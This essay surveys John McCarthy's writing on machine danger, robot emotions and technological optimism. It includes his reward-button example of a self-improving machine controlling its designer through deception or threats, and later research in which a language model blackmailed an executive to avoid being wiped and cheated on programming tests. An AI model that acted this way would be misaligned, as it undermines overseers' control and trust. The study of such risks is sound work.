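# John McCarthy on the dangers of intelligent machines and on technological pessimism

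## Who McCarthy was and what he wrote about machine danger in 1972

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence and spent most of his career trying to create it. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, thought they were unlikely to try to take over, and considered most pessimism about technology mistaken. *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, describes his career. In August 1955 McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, joined Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958, at the Massachusetts Institute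 of Technology (MIT), he began work on Lisp, which soon became AI researchers' favourite programming language. He moved to Stanford in 1962 and started the project that grew into the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

For most of that time, he held that an intelligent program should store what it knows as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by reasoning from them. He set this out in a 1958 paper on the "Advice Taker", a proposed program that would start from a list of premises, draw conclusions, and carry out any conclusion that was an instruction. He had earlier toyed with modeling a brain and its surroundings as a pair of finite automata (abstract machines that step between a fixed number of states). The mathematician John von Neumann urged him to write this up, but McCarthy dropped it because he saw no way to represent knowledge in the structure of such an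 automaton, as he explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007).

McCarthy argued for logical sentences because a true sentence is useful in many more situations than a program written for one job. People can also read these sentences, which matters for the question of danger. Someone who wants to know why an Advice Taker chose an action can, at least in principle, look up the premises that led to it. McCarthy's work on the theory of computation had a similar aim. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, described it as an effort to replace debugging with computer-checked proofs that programs meet their specifications.

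When McCarthy thought about human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, he usually assumed that its builders had first worked out what intelligence is. He defined intelligence by the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. According to Nilsson, he thought that many discoveries still stood between the programs of his day and general human competence. Much of his calm about danger depends on his expectation that understanding would come first, as two documents from early 1972 show.

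### The draft article "Robots"

The earlier of them, *Robots* (McCarthy, 1972), is a piece for general readers in a computer file dated 6 February 1972. It lists six problems that researchers would have to solve. Most concern knowledge and perception: which facts a robot needs about its situation, how it can predict the results of its actions, and how it can find the people in a television picture. Another concerns purposes, including the restrictions that people would like robots to observe. For the fifth, McCarthy asked how we can be sure that intelligent robots "will behave nicely, and won't get notions of conquering the world", either for themselves or for people who would like to conquer it.

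That addition puts misuse by ambitious humans next to the ambitions of the machine, and McCarthy treated the whole question as a research problem, like computer vision. He wrote that nobody had solved any of the six problems but that a start had been made on all of them. What he meant is clear enough for vision, since his laboratory had had a system since 1967 that located blocks by camera and sorted them by size, but he gave no example for good behaviour. The draft then turns to chess programs and breaks off in the middle of a list about game-playing, without returning to good behaviour.

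It is unconfirmed whether the question about good behaviour ever appeared in print. In *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics*, McCarthy (1978) mentioned that he had written the article on robots for a Britannica yearbook of science and technology. The draft was probably meant for that yearbook, since it has a plain style and a note introducing the author. The list of outside publications in Earnest's report of July 1973 has no such article under McCarthy's name, but this is weak evidence against publication because the list also lacks a paper of his on home computer terminals that a Basel publisher had brought out in 1972. Even if the article was printed, it may have differed from the draft.

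### Serbelloni

The other document is a letter, dated 21 April 1972, to Donald Michie, a former wartime codebreaker who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. Michie was organising a conference, and McCarthy wrote to tell him what position he would take there.

Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the event from archives. The Rockefeller Foundation funded it and hosted it at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. Ten men took part, nearly all of them from AI research or the computer industry; the one layman was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland. Michie first wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker" but ended up with "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which left more room for positive effects. The reading he chose included a 1966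 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines by his old colleague Jack Good, and an essay on computers and society by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who later became AI's best-known critic from inside the field. He also handed out a questionnaire, which included a question on whether the risk of an eventual machine "take-over" was significant.

The risk of a takeover was on the agenda in 1972, and McCarthy wrote his letter for people who were going to discuss it.

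### The letter to Michie

He began with the claim that it is probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take. Some fundamental discoveries were missing, and most likely researchers had not even identified the fundamental problems, so that progress might have to wait for a Newton or an Einstein. It could take five hundred years, or only five. (Michie's questionnaire offered a scale from five years to fifty.)

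Then he turned to science fiction, which he thought had misled people in several ways. He found stories about robots and humans as equal partners implausible because the equality would not last. A machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent as soon as someone ran it on the next generation of computer, even if it never redesigned itself.

He thought it just as unlikely that robots would develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because human motivation is complicated and programmers would have to deliberately reproduce it in a computer. He wrote that it would be "easier and better" to have computers tell us how to achieve our goals within given constraints. He later expanded this argument about human-like drives (wants that a machine would hold for their own sake).

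McCarthy instead recommended an advice-only system, an AI that reports the consequences of possible actions and leaves people to choose and act. He argued that the stories in which people hand control to computers and get a nasty surprise were unlikely to come true, because adequate safeguards could be devised so that people would understand the consequences of acting on a computer's advice. He thought AI would help them understand the effects of different policies much better than before. He was more confident here than in the draft of eleven weeks earlier, where he treated the good behaviour of robots as an open problem. The two positions are compatible, since he could believe the problem had a solution without having found it. But he named no particular safeguard and did not explain how people would check the advice of a machine that, by his own account, would have quickly surpassed them.

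McCarthy thought the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation. He treated this as part of the larger question of what people would want if they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He asked whether there is an infinite amount to discover, and whether humanity would still care to occupy the galaxy.

McCarthy argued that policy on the use of human-level AI could wait, for two reasons. By the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies. And once they had an intelligent system, one of the first things to ask it would be what those consequences were. The second reason assumes that the system answers honestly and that its owners can tell whether it does, which is plausible if they understand its reasoning but much less so otherwise.

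McCarthy also responded to a suggestion that scientists should refuse AI's help in making discoveries, as mountaineers refuse to land on the summit by helicopter. He answered that if science was to become a game, it should do so later rather than sooner, because humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. AI was in any case still a long way from helping with scientific work.

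McCarthy thought the AI of the near future would not differ in kind from other gains in productivity. He expected greater social consequences from the "home console", a terminal in each household with access to information systems. This was a favourite project of his, and for a 1970 meeting in Bordeaux he had written about home terminals with a keyboard and a screen for pages of text and pictures (McCarthy, 1972). Thirty years later he reread the paper and awarded himself "quite a few prophet points". He closed the letter to Michie by doubting whether the conference was much use, as the participants might just waste each other's time.

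### The reward button

McCarthy wrote that a lot depends on whether people achieve AI by understanding the nature of intelligence and programming computers accordingly. He advocated that approach and thought it the most likely to succeed. Another way was to build a system that improves itself without humans understanding the improvements, which he wrote "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding".

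McCarthy's example is a machine whose program directs it to get its designer to press a reward button. The machine may find it easier to do this "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

McCarthy left out some steps, which can be filled in as follows. A system that improves itself needs some test of which changes count as improvements, and an obvious one is the approval of the person in charge. So the designer installs a button, presses it when he likes what the machine has done, and programs the machine to keep changes that bring more presses. He thinks of a press as a sign that he is satisfied, but the machine's program refers only to the press itself. This difference isn't visible as long as the machine can get presses only by doing good work.

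The machine can get the button pressed in two ways. It can find out what the designer wants and supply it, which takes work for every press and more whenever he changes his mind. Or it can gain control of him by deception, threats or some other means, after which he presses the button whether or not he is pleased. Suppose, for illustration, that pleasing him takes one hour of work per press and gaining control of him takes a thousand hours, once. A machine that expects to need only a hundred more presses does better to keep pleasing him, but if it expects to need a million, gaining control takes far less work.

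A weak machine looks obedient because any attempt to take control would fail, and the designer would notice and switch it off. As the machine improves, obeying and taking control both get easier, but it has to obey again for every press, while it has to take control only once. At some point, taking control becomes less work overall. Since by assumption nobody understands the improvements, nobody can look inside the program and see that this has happened.

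No one in this story programs the machine to want power. The machine pursues control over its designer only as a subgoal, because it helps get the button pressed. This seems to conflict with McCarthy's earlier claim that a goal of power would have to be built in deliberately. The two are consistent if the earlier claim is only about wanting power for its own sake, as humans do. But then the claim is much less reassuring than it seems, because a designer controlled by his machine is no better off if the machine wants that control only as a means. McCarthy did not draw this conclusion in the letter, saying only that existing efforts along these lines were too primitive to be dangerous.

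McCarthy's reassurances are better read as conditional on people building AI by understanding intelligence. In that case, he thought, they could leave out human-like drives, follow the reasoning behind the machine's advice and safely put off questions of policy. He offered no such assurance about AI built without that understanding, beyond an unexplained reference to precautions. How well his views have lasted therefore depends heavily on how AI has been built since then.

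### Public and private

McCarthy wrote the letter to one colleague, and it survives among the old computer files of the Stanford laboratory. Powell found a "planned speech" by McCarthy with the same date in the Rockefeller Foundation's archive, and the sentence she quotes from it matches the letter word for word. The speech is probably the same text, which Michie or someone else passed on to the funder.

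It is harder to establish how much of this McCarthy said at the villa. Powell shows that he attended as an expert speaker, correcting the historian Margaret Boden, who wrote that he refused to go. Powell's account of the discussion relies mainly on an outline by Cordell Green, a Stanford computer scientist. Green's list of risks included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", which is close to McCarthy's worry about machines that nobody understands, but nothing ties the phrase to McCarthy. The group jointly concluded that the social consequences of computing were growing in importance and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, a cautious position that committed nobody to anything.

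Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in saying it was too early to speculate, and that they said it because of their own confident forecasts and worries about funding. In McCarthy's case she emphasizes the forecasts, and the letter supports this, since he counted on AI itself to help settle the policy questions. But the words "too early to speculate", which she attributes to him, come from Boden, who also says he stayed at home. In the letter he speculated freely, including about the galaxy, but wanted to postpone policy.

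His public record from these years has little on the subject. Earnest's list of publications has fourteen entries that begin with McCarthy's name. Judging by their titles, they deal with logic, programming, time-sharing and robot vision, and none deals with danger. He did write about robot safety in the 1978 statement, in response to a company that promised a household robot for $4,000, which he called a fake. His concern there was that a robot could run into children and furniture, and he thought it would take several years to certify one as safe for the home. The question about conquering the world comes from a draft that may not have been printed in that form, and the reward button comes from a letter to a friend.

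## His argument that robots need not have human drives or emotions

McCarthy was willing to describe machines in mental terms. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), an article he drafted for *Psychology Today*, he defended people who say that a cash machine "thinks" their account is empty. He held that a mental word is justified when it conveys something that people can't conveniently say in another way. Such words let people predict a machine's behaviour by what he called the principle of rationality, that it "will do what it thinks will achieve its goals". By this standard, a machine can have some mental qualities without having others. A thermostat, for example, has only three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or all right), and it does not believe that it is a thermostat.

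McCarthy also wanted to leave emotions out of robots. The machines of 1983 had almost none, and he thought it would be a bad idea to add them because people already have enough trouble working out their duties to one another and to animals. He did not want robots that anyone could feel sorry for, or that could feel sorry for themselves.

His rough notes for the piece, *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy, 1983), extend this to drives. He writes "We don't want Asimov's third law", the rule in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot must protect its own existence. He also observes that a computer isn't hungry for electricity. It needs power to run but doesn't want it unless someone programs it to. McCarthy jokes about a programming shop that offers to make a customer's program love him, then asks whether he would also like it to be jealous when he uses other programs. The joke fits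 his view that a program would feel love or jealousy only if someone asked for that.

McCarthy ended the article by warning that computers would get the psychology "that is convenient to their designers", and that they would be "fascist bastards" if those designers didn't think twice. He was criticizing programmers who treat users as idiots in need of control, and thought they should instead treat the program as a servant and the user as its master. He assumed that designers decide what psychology a machine has.

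### The argument of 1995

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) argued that robots would not have emotions unless someone built them in. Most of the paper is about what robots should have in common with people. He argued that a robot working in the ordinary world must know facts about its own mind, such as that it cannot answer a question from memory and has to look elsewhere. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, a reply to a philosopher, McCarthy (1997) added that a robot needs a journal of its past beliefs and actions, a way of observing its own goals, and a record of how it arrived at each belief. He thought these abilities made up a substantial fraction of human consciousness, and that robots could have them without a human emotional structure.

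By consciousness McCarthy meant a part of memory, the part that holds the ideas a mind is currently reasoning with. His section on emotions starts from that picture and goes roughly as follows:

1. Human reasoning works mainly on the ideas of which the person is conscious at that moment. Other ideas wait in the background, and various processes bring them in.
2. Much reasoning is nonmonotonic, which means that an extra premise can cancel a conclusion. (Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and drops the conclusion on remembering that Tweety is a penguin.) What people conclude therefore depends on which ideas happen to be conscious.
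3. Emotions influence thought by letting ideas in. Anger brings up ideas about its target and about ways of attacking it.
4. In humans the gate is chemical, and it admits whole classes of ideas at once. A paranoid man may lose his belief that the CIA is following him when he takes his medicine, and regain it when he stops. His blood chemistry can't encode a complicated theory about the CIA, but it can let in ideas about threats from wherever he stores them.
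5. People inherited this mechanism from animals, which it suits well.
6. Building something similar into a machine would take a special effort.

He concluded that human-like emotions are not an automatic by-product of human-level intelligence.

By "special effort" he meant that a programmer would have to decide to give a machine emotions, not that doing so would be hard. The method he described in one sentence was to keep a few numbers in the system, such as a level of fear, and let them control which sentences enter short-term memory. His claim is plausible for a machine whose programmer writes every part, but much less clear for one that acquires its parts in training, a case his argument doesn't cover. Hand-built machines also pose a difficulty for the claim, since any reasoner with a small working memory needs some way of choosing what to put in it.

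### Sloman and Croucher's reply in advance

McCarthy was arguing against Sloman and Croucher, who held in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Something that fulfils or violates one motive, in reality or only in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Aaron Sloman, who worked on AI and philosophy at the University of Sussex, put the main idea more briefly in a message to an online discussion group, *Emotions* (Sloman, 1990). An intelligent agent has limited resources and many sources of motivation that often change, and it acts in a world that it largely cannot predict. To cope with these conditions, it needs mechanisms that can, incidentally, generate emotional states.

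Suppose a robot is cooking when a smoke alarm sounds upstairs. It can't reconsider all its goals every second, so it needs a mechanism that interrupts the cooking before it has worked out how serious the alarm is. If the robot then finds that it can't get upstairs, the same mechanism may keep interrupting and ruin the meal. The mechanism sometimes behaves like distress, even though no programmer built distress into the robot.

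Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling one, and thought that feeling one takes additional machinery for self-monitoring. He thought that nausea or being startled would need a body or a simulation of one, but that an intelligence with hardly any body could be excited by the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it failed.

Both sides accepted that the full range of human emotions needs extra machinery, but they disagreed about the interrupt. McCarthy wanted the robot to list its reactions to danger among its goals and rank them with the others. That works if the robot has time to rank them. Otherwise something faster and cruder has to take over, and whether to call that fear is partly a question of wording. Scheutz treats the matter as empirical in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, arguing that affective mechanisms can help an agent make good enough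 decisions under time pressure and that researchers should compare them with the alternatives. Sloman's case also depends on the agent having many independent motives. McCarthy's robot has only the goals people give it, so it should have fewer conflicts, though many would return in a household where several people give it orders.

### Rules for designers

One practical rule McCarthy drew from this was that a robot should not panic. He used "panic" to mean reacting directly to a perception of danger instead of reasoning about it.

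McCarthy also thought that a robot's subgoals should not become independent of the goals they serve. He wrote that this can happen in children, who learn ideas of good and bad in order to please their parents, after which the ideas can become independent of that motive. His rule doesn't cover the reward-button machine in his 1972 letter, which is dangerous even though its subgoal, controlling its designer, never becomes independent of its goal.

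He also wanted to avoid robots that are reasonable targets for sympathy or dislike. If robots were visibly sad, bored or angry, he argued, people, starting with children, would react to them as persons. Robots would then end up with some status in human society, which he thought was "complicated enough already".

Scheutz argues that a robot's blank manner may not be harmless, because people treat a lack of expression as an expression. An old woman in pain, for example, may think the robot helping her out of bed doesn't care. He admits that robots with genuine affect might suffer, and that robots with fake affect could exploit people's attachments to them, but he concludes that building affective robots is the lesser evil. McCarthy's answer, which he tried out in fiction, was to change what people expect by making robots that nobody would mistake for a person.

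### "The Robot and the Baby"

*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004) is a short story that he began in 2001. In it, American law imposes a not-a-person principle on household robots from 2055. The robot R781 looks like a giant metal spider and speaks in a slightly repellent, sexless voice. It may not talk to children under eight. Lawmakers fear that children who mistake robots for people will have psychological difficulties and later start a movement for robots' rights. The robots have no desires of their own, and it is illegal to program any into them.

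R781 works for Eliza Rambo, an addict who neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. It tells her that he will die without human love, and she tells it, with an obscenity, to love him itself. It cannot love, so it considers whether to simulate love, which would make Travis believe that it is a person. McCarthy prints the reasoning from the robot's diary, including these values:

| Outcome or action | Value |
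|---|---|
| Informing the authorities about the owner | −1.02 |
| A person believes that a robot is a person | −0.900 |
| Travis dies | −0.883 |
| Simulating love for Travis | 0.902 |

The robot compares 0.902 with the principle's 0.900 and decides to simulate love. McCarthy doesn't show how it arrives at 0.902. It wraps itself in a blanket, makes a face like a Barbie doll's and finds a program for a motherly voice. Travis drinks his bottle. Eliza throws them both out, and the police nearly shoot the robot, mistaking it for a kidnapper.

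The value of the child's life, 0.883, would not alone have been enough to make the robot simulate love, since it was less than 0.900. The manufacturer, Robot Central, confirms that the robot acted only because Eliza's order raised the value of simulating love enough. Calling child welfare, the obvious remedy, was ruled out because privacy campaigners had lobbied for it to carry a greater penalty than the child's death.

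A committee finds that R781 followed its original program and did not malfunction, and that adding 0.05 to coefficient c221, the penalty for simulating a human, would prevent a repeat. If c221 is the 0.900 in the diary, it would rise to 0.950 and the next robot would let the child die. The committee splits on whether to recommend the change. Robot Central then points out that R781 will drop Travis "like a hot potato" once it computes that he can barely survive without it. The members vote 10 to 5 to order R781 to keep caring for him.

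McCarthy concedes a good deal here about how rules can misfire. Each penalty has a sensible purpose, but different people set them for different reasons, and under the combined penalties the robot saves a child by a margin of only 0.002. The proposed correction would stop the robot from breaking the rule, but it would also prevent the rescue. Because the robot has no attachment to the child, as McCarthy wanted, people have to notice when it is about to stop providing care and order it to continue. They manage this because the robot waits for orders and keeps its diary in sentences they can read.

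The not-a-person principle doesn't hold up well either. The incident increases demand for child-care robots, and the government allows them five years later. Many children become more attached to their robot nannies than to their parents, so manufacturers make the nannies somewhat severe.

When Eliza sues, the head of Robot Central consults an AI system under a rule that McCarthy dates to the 1990s: "Never ask an AI system what to do." Users should instead ask about the consequences of the different things they might do. The rule applies the 1972 letter's idea of an advice-only system to how people use AI. The system describes 43 possible actions. The head likes the option of asking the public whether to fight the lawsuit, partly because he is sentimental about robots, and the system forecasts that 82% will tell him to fight. He fights for a few weeks and then settles. The choice remains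 his, though the system had worked out what he should say to the public to get the answer he wanted.

### Emotion-like states in language models

McCarthy expected that a machine would have emotions only if its designers made a special effort to build them in. Large language models are a good test of this because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity on those stories, and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in unrelated text where a person would feel that emotion. They seem to come largely from the first stage of training, before developers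 shape the model into an assistant. In that stage the model learns to predict human writing, and representing a character's desperation helps it predict what the character will do next.

The patterns affect what the model does. In one test it acted as a company's email assistant and learned that an executive was about to have it wiped and that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the rate rose to 72%, and when they weakened it or strengthened "calm", the rate fell to zero. Some of the model's written reasoning in these runs was about its own survival, although nobody had given it a rule to protect itself, such as Asimov's third law. In another test, on programming tasks it could not honestly complete, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers greatly weakened "desperate" and about 70% when they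 greatly strengthened it.

Developers' later training can amplify or reduce such tendencies. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B showed strong frustration or despair, against less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Before the later training, Gemma had been much like two other families, Qwen and OLMo, but that training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. Extra training on only 280 pairs of distressed and calm answers cut Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%.

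Models of this kind pick up emotion-like behaviour from human text, and developers have to work to reduce it, whereas McCarthy expected the work to lie in adding it. This doesn't refute his claim about intelligence as such, since a machine that had learned without human writing might have none of this behaviour. But it does undermine the reassurance he drew from that claim. It also undermines his prediction that machines would get a psychology convenient to their designers, since Gemma's breakdowns suit nobody.

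Researchers disagree about whether these states should be called emotions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply to the Anthropic work that an emotion has to reorganise processing. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They see none of this in Claude, whose emotion patterns shift its output as any other feature of the context would. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state, and found that the patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, including the user's or a fictional character's.

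McCarthy's own criterion was less demanding, because he required only that an emotion change which ideas come to mind. There is some sign of this in one programming task. In a run without interference, the model ended by accepting that the test was too strict, while in a run with "desperate" turned up, it searched the test for a pattern to exploit. But the model also cheated on 30% of the runs without interference, so it could think of cheating without the change, and a few transcripts can't show that anything like McCarthy's gate exists.

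None of this shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim it does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model could inherit the relations among fear, anger and joy from human text without having emotions of its own. Evidence that it had its own emotions would have to track the system's own history. Whether a model feels anything hardly matters for McCarthy's worry about machines that act badly. In the abstract of a later revision of his 1995 paper, he wrote that robots apparently wouldn't need qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to show any human behaviour. But feeling matters a great deal for his worry about taking on new duties, since people may owe something to a machine that suffers but nothing to one that only writes as if it did.

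His rule about sympathy is a poor guide for developers here, because it concerns what people can see. In some runs where "desperate" made Claude cheat, its text showed no sign of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotion may only teach it to conceal its internal states. The calmer Gemma may be an exception, as Soligo and colleagues found signs that their training had reduced the internal states as well as the outbursts. They would still prefer developers to prevent the instability earlier in training.

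## His case against technological pessimism

McCarthy thought people were too gloomy about technology in general, and he argued this in more detail than his views on robots. He and S. J. Kline, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, sketched the argument in *A Proposal for a Statement of the Scientific Basis for Optimism* (1974), a draft invitation to a meeting of scientists. They wanted the scientists to consider a statement that a technological civilization with a high standard of living can continue indefinitely, for example until the sun uses up its hydrogen. Until the late 1960s most people took something like this for granted. Kline and McCarthy thought the loss of confidence was affecting policy, because a country plans differently if it expects to run out of resources.

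Their two provisos were that the world avoid nuclear war and limit its population in the near future. Both depend on politics, which they otherwise wanted to leave out. Scientists could support the statement without agreeing on how to organise society, how to divide the wealth, or what energy policy to follow next year.

This made the argument much easier, because for each feared shortage Kline and McCarthy had to show only that at least one adequate solution exists, as in a mathematical existence proof. In the statement they might assert, for instance, that the United States has enough uranium and thorium for millions of years and that solar power stations would also work, without ruling on which is better. They expected their descendants to choose, and thought their own opinions would by then be "of only historical interest". They planned to rely partly on substitutes for minerals, and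 on synthesis for food if farming fell short. They also wanted to show that people could avoid poisoning themselves, prevent ice ages and offset any damage to the climate.

They planned to write a bare statement of opinion first, then a version that could survive scientific criticism, and finally one for the public. They expected to have to admit gaps, especially on resources and climate control.

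### Doing the sums

McCarthy returned to the project in *Progress and Its Sustainability*, a set of web pages that he began in February 1995. His slogan was "He who refuses to do arithmetic is doomed to talk nonsense." He argued that material progress, the rise in wealth, health and comfort that technology has brought since about the seventeenth century, can continue for as long as anyone cares to imagine. He claimed that even 15 billion people could reach American living standards and keep them. He assumed no new science and very little new technology. He had also relaxed the proviso about population, which he now called possibly important but not urgent, because birth rates had dropped below replacement in rich countries and growth was slowing in most others.

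McCarthy's treatment of rubbish is typical. Americans threw away about 375 million tons a year. If rubbish is as dense as water, each ton fills a cubic metre, so a year's worth piled 10 metres high would cover 37.5 square kilometres, a square about six kilometres on a side. A century of rubbish at that rate would need a square about 61 kilometres on a side, and the United States plainly has room for this. The calculation leaves out leaks, smells and the people who live nearby, but he was asking whether Americans would drown in garbage.

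Some people argued from the second law of thermodynamics that refining ever poorer ores must take ever more energy. McCarthy agreed, but pointed out that the minimum energy needed rises very slowly. Separating one mole of a substance (a fixed number of atoms, weighing 63.5 grams in the case of copper) from n moles of other material takes at least RT ln n, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and ln the natural logarithm. At room temperature RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so the minimum is about 17 kilojoules when n is a thousand and about 34 when n is a million, which means that making the ore a thousand times poorer only doubles it.

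McCarthy noted that American mines were already working copper ore only ten times richer than the average rock of the earth's crust. By his formula, extracting copper from average rock instead would take an additional RT ln 10, or about 5.7 kilojoules a mole. That is 0.025 kilowatt-hours for a kilogram of copper, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for two and a half hours. He joked that, by the same formula, extracting a single atom of uranium from the entire earth would take less energy than the atom would yield. The calculation supports this. The earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the minimum energy for extraction would be roughly 290 kilojoules a mole, while splitting a mole of uranium releases about 19 billion kilojoules.

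Real mines come nowhere near this minimum. With present methods, getting the same copper from ore ten times poorer means digging up and crushing about ten times as much rock, so that part of the cost goes up tenfold. McCarthy accepted that extraction costs more than the formula requires, but replied that the second law isn't the reason. He thought society could afford it because the extractive industries made up only four percent of American GDP. But if all their costs rose tenfold, they would equal 40 percent of that GDP. This is a worst case, since people would find substitutes and better methods long before then, but it shows that the slow growth of a logarithm isn't enough to prove that poorer ores would be affordable.

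Researchers who take depletion more seriously estimate the energy that extraction would take in practice instead. *Producing metals from common rock* models the energy needed to extract gold from bare rock with current technology. The Exergoecology Portal has a more general measure, the useful energy needed to bring a mineral scattered through the crust back to the concentration found in a mine. These are better tests of affordability than RT ln n, although the results change as technology does.

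McCarthy had two other arguments about minerals. The first was that using a metal doesn't destroy it, so scrap heaps will eventually serve as ore. The second was that metals had been getting cheaper. In 1980 the environmentalist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would rise in price by 1990. Ehrlich lost and paid about $600. The argument from scrap is better, because ten years of prices are weak evidence about the next thousand years.

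### Energy for billions of years

Cheap energy supports most of the other claims, since with enough of it people can desalinate water and refine poor ores. McCarthy held that nuclear and solar energy would each last for several billion years. His nuclear estimate relied on the work of the physicist Bernard Cohen. In *Breeder reactors*, Cohen (1983) argued that reactors which make more fuel than they use could supply all the world's energy, at the prices of the time, for the 5 billion years the sun has left. Known uranium would last ordinary reactors only a few decades, so the estimate depends on breeders and on getting uranium from seawater.

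Steve Fetter estimated in Scientific American in 2009 that the sea holds about 4.5 billion tons of uranium, enough for 60,000 years at the rate reactors were then using it. Breeder reactors need less than one percent as much, so with them the supply would last more than six million years at the same level of energy production. But nuclear plants supplied only a small part of the world's energy, and 15 billion people living like Americans would use far more energy than the world did then. For the supply to last billions of years, rivers would have to keep washing new uranium into the sea, or miners would have to extract it from ordinary rock.

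The exact number hardly matters to anyone alive, since a few thousand years would be enough. The price matters more, and Fetter wrote that neither technology was economical yet. McCarthy expected this. No company will develop a way to use poor ores while it can still buy rich ones, so the absence of the technology doesn't prove either that it is impossible or that it will be cheap.

Breeders also make plutonium, which people can use in bombs. In his lecture slides, *The Sustainability of Material Progress*, McCarthy (2006) wrote that we would have to face the risk of someone diverting the plutonium and do our best. His main solution for energy therefore makes his proviso about nuclear war somewhat harder to meet.

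### "Better safe than sorry"

McCarthy considered the general objection that, given all this uncertainty, it is better to be safe than sorry. He agreed, but argued that progress is much more likely to be safe than stagnation is. He thought limits on progress would cause deaths through poverty and leave humanity less able to deal with the emergencies that are bound to come.

This is a strong reply to people who want to stop growth altogether. It is weaker against someone who worries about one technology, because a society can restrict that technology and still get richer. It is also weaker when progress itself causes the emergency than when the emergency comes from outside, like an asteroid. McCarthy knew of such cases. In 1972 he wrote that a self-improving machine might be dangerous without precautions.

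McCarthy discussed menaces to human survival, which he thought people would probably avoid. One of the 2006 slides lists an asteroid, climate change, a stop in the Gulf Stream, a super disease, super terrorism (with a question mark) and nuclear war. The slide doesn't list intelligent machines, but this is only weak evidence of what he thought about them, because the lecture was mainly about resources. He considered nuclear war the worst of the six but much less likely since the Soviet collapse. McCarthy (2007), in *World Peace*, went further, writing that "World peace is what we have", with only minor wars and no prospect of a major one that would threaten Western civilization. That claim has been harder to defend since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

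In *What Futures Shall We Make?*, McCarthy also disputed the claim that technological progress was accelerating. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared what new technologies would do, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to it, both believed that it was. McCarthy thought progress in daily life had been slow since the Second World War, and he regretted this. In his view, telephones, cars, refrigerators and washing machines had changed households more than anything since, and the only recent appliance he considered comparable was the microwave oven. He made an exception for the Internet and the Web, which he ranked with cars, radio and television.

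His comparison is fair about household comfort, but it doesn't really answer Joy, because a technology can be dangerous long before it changes life at home. McCarthy's long-range calculations also depend on slow change. After McCarthy's death, Anatoly_Vorobey pointed out in *Sustainability of Human Progress* that these calculations assume a civilization that keeps its basic structure and only grows.

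### The quarrel with Weizenbaum

In 1976 McCarthy had a sharper dispute with Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT over whether there are things computers should not do. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, Weizenbaum's secretary started using it one day in 1966 and soon asked him to leave the room to give her privacy. Her request disturbed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers become able to do them.

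McCarthy reviewed the book harshly. He took its main points to be that computers can't reason as powerfully as humans, that there are tasks nobody should program them to do, that science has given people a wrong view of life and is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. He traced these positions to the politics of the "new left". He saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. He agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, but did not think psychotherapy was such a task.

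Weizenbaum wrote that those who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do", a sentence McCarthy also found "menacing". McCarthy thought that applying it to an actual case would take a priesthood, and that priests soon gather around any possible centre of power. He has a point, since people who interpret a moral rule that nobody can apply without them gain a good deal of power.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered each charge. He had written that he saw no way to set a bound on a computer's intelligence. He claimed that because a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, its intelligence must always remain alien to some human concerns. He did not think science was false, but he thought it was impoverishing when people took it as the only legitimate view of the world. In reply to the claim that science is the main source of knowledge,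 he asked how McCarthy knew that his children were his own. He also thought McCarthy had reversed the meaning of his sentence about knowing what to do, which was that people don't need experts to guide them on moral questions.

On therapy, he replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and he did not think such a result deserved to be called a cure.

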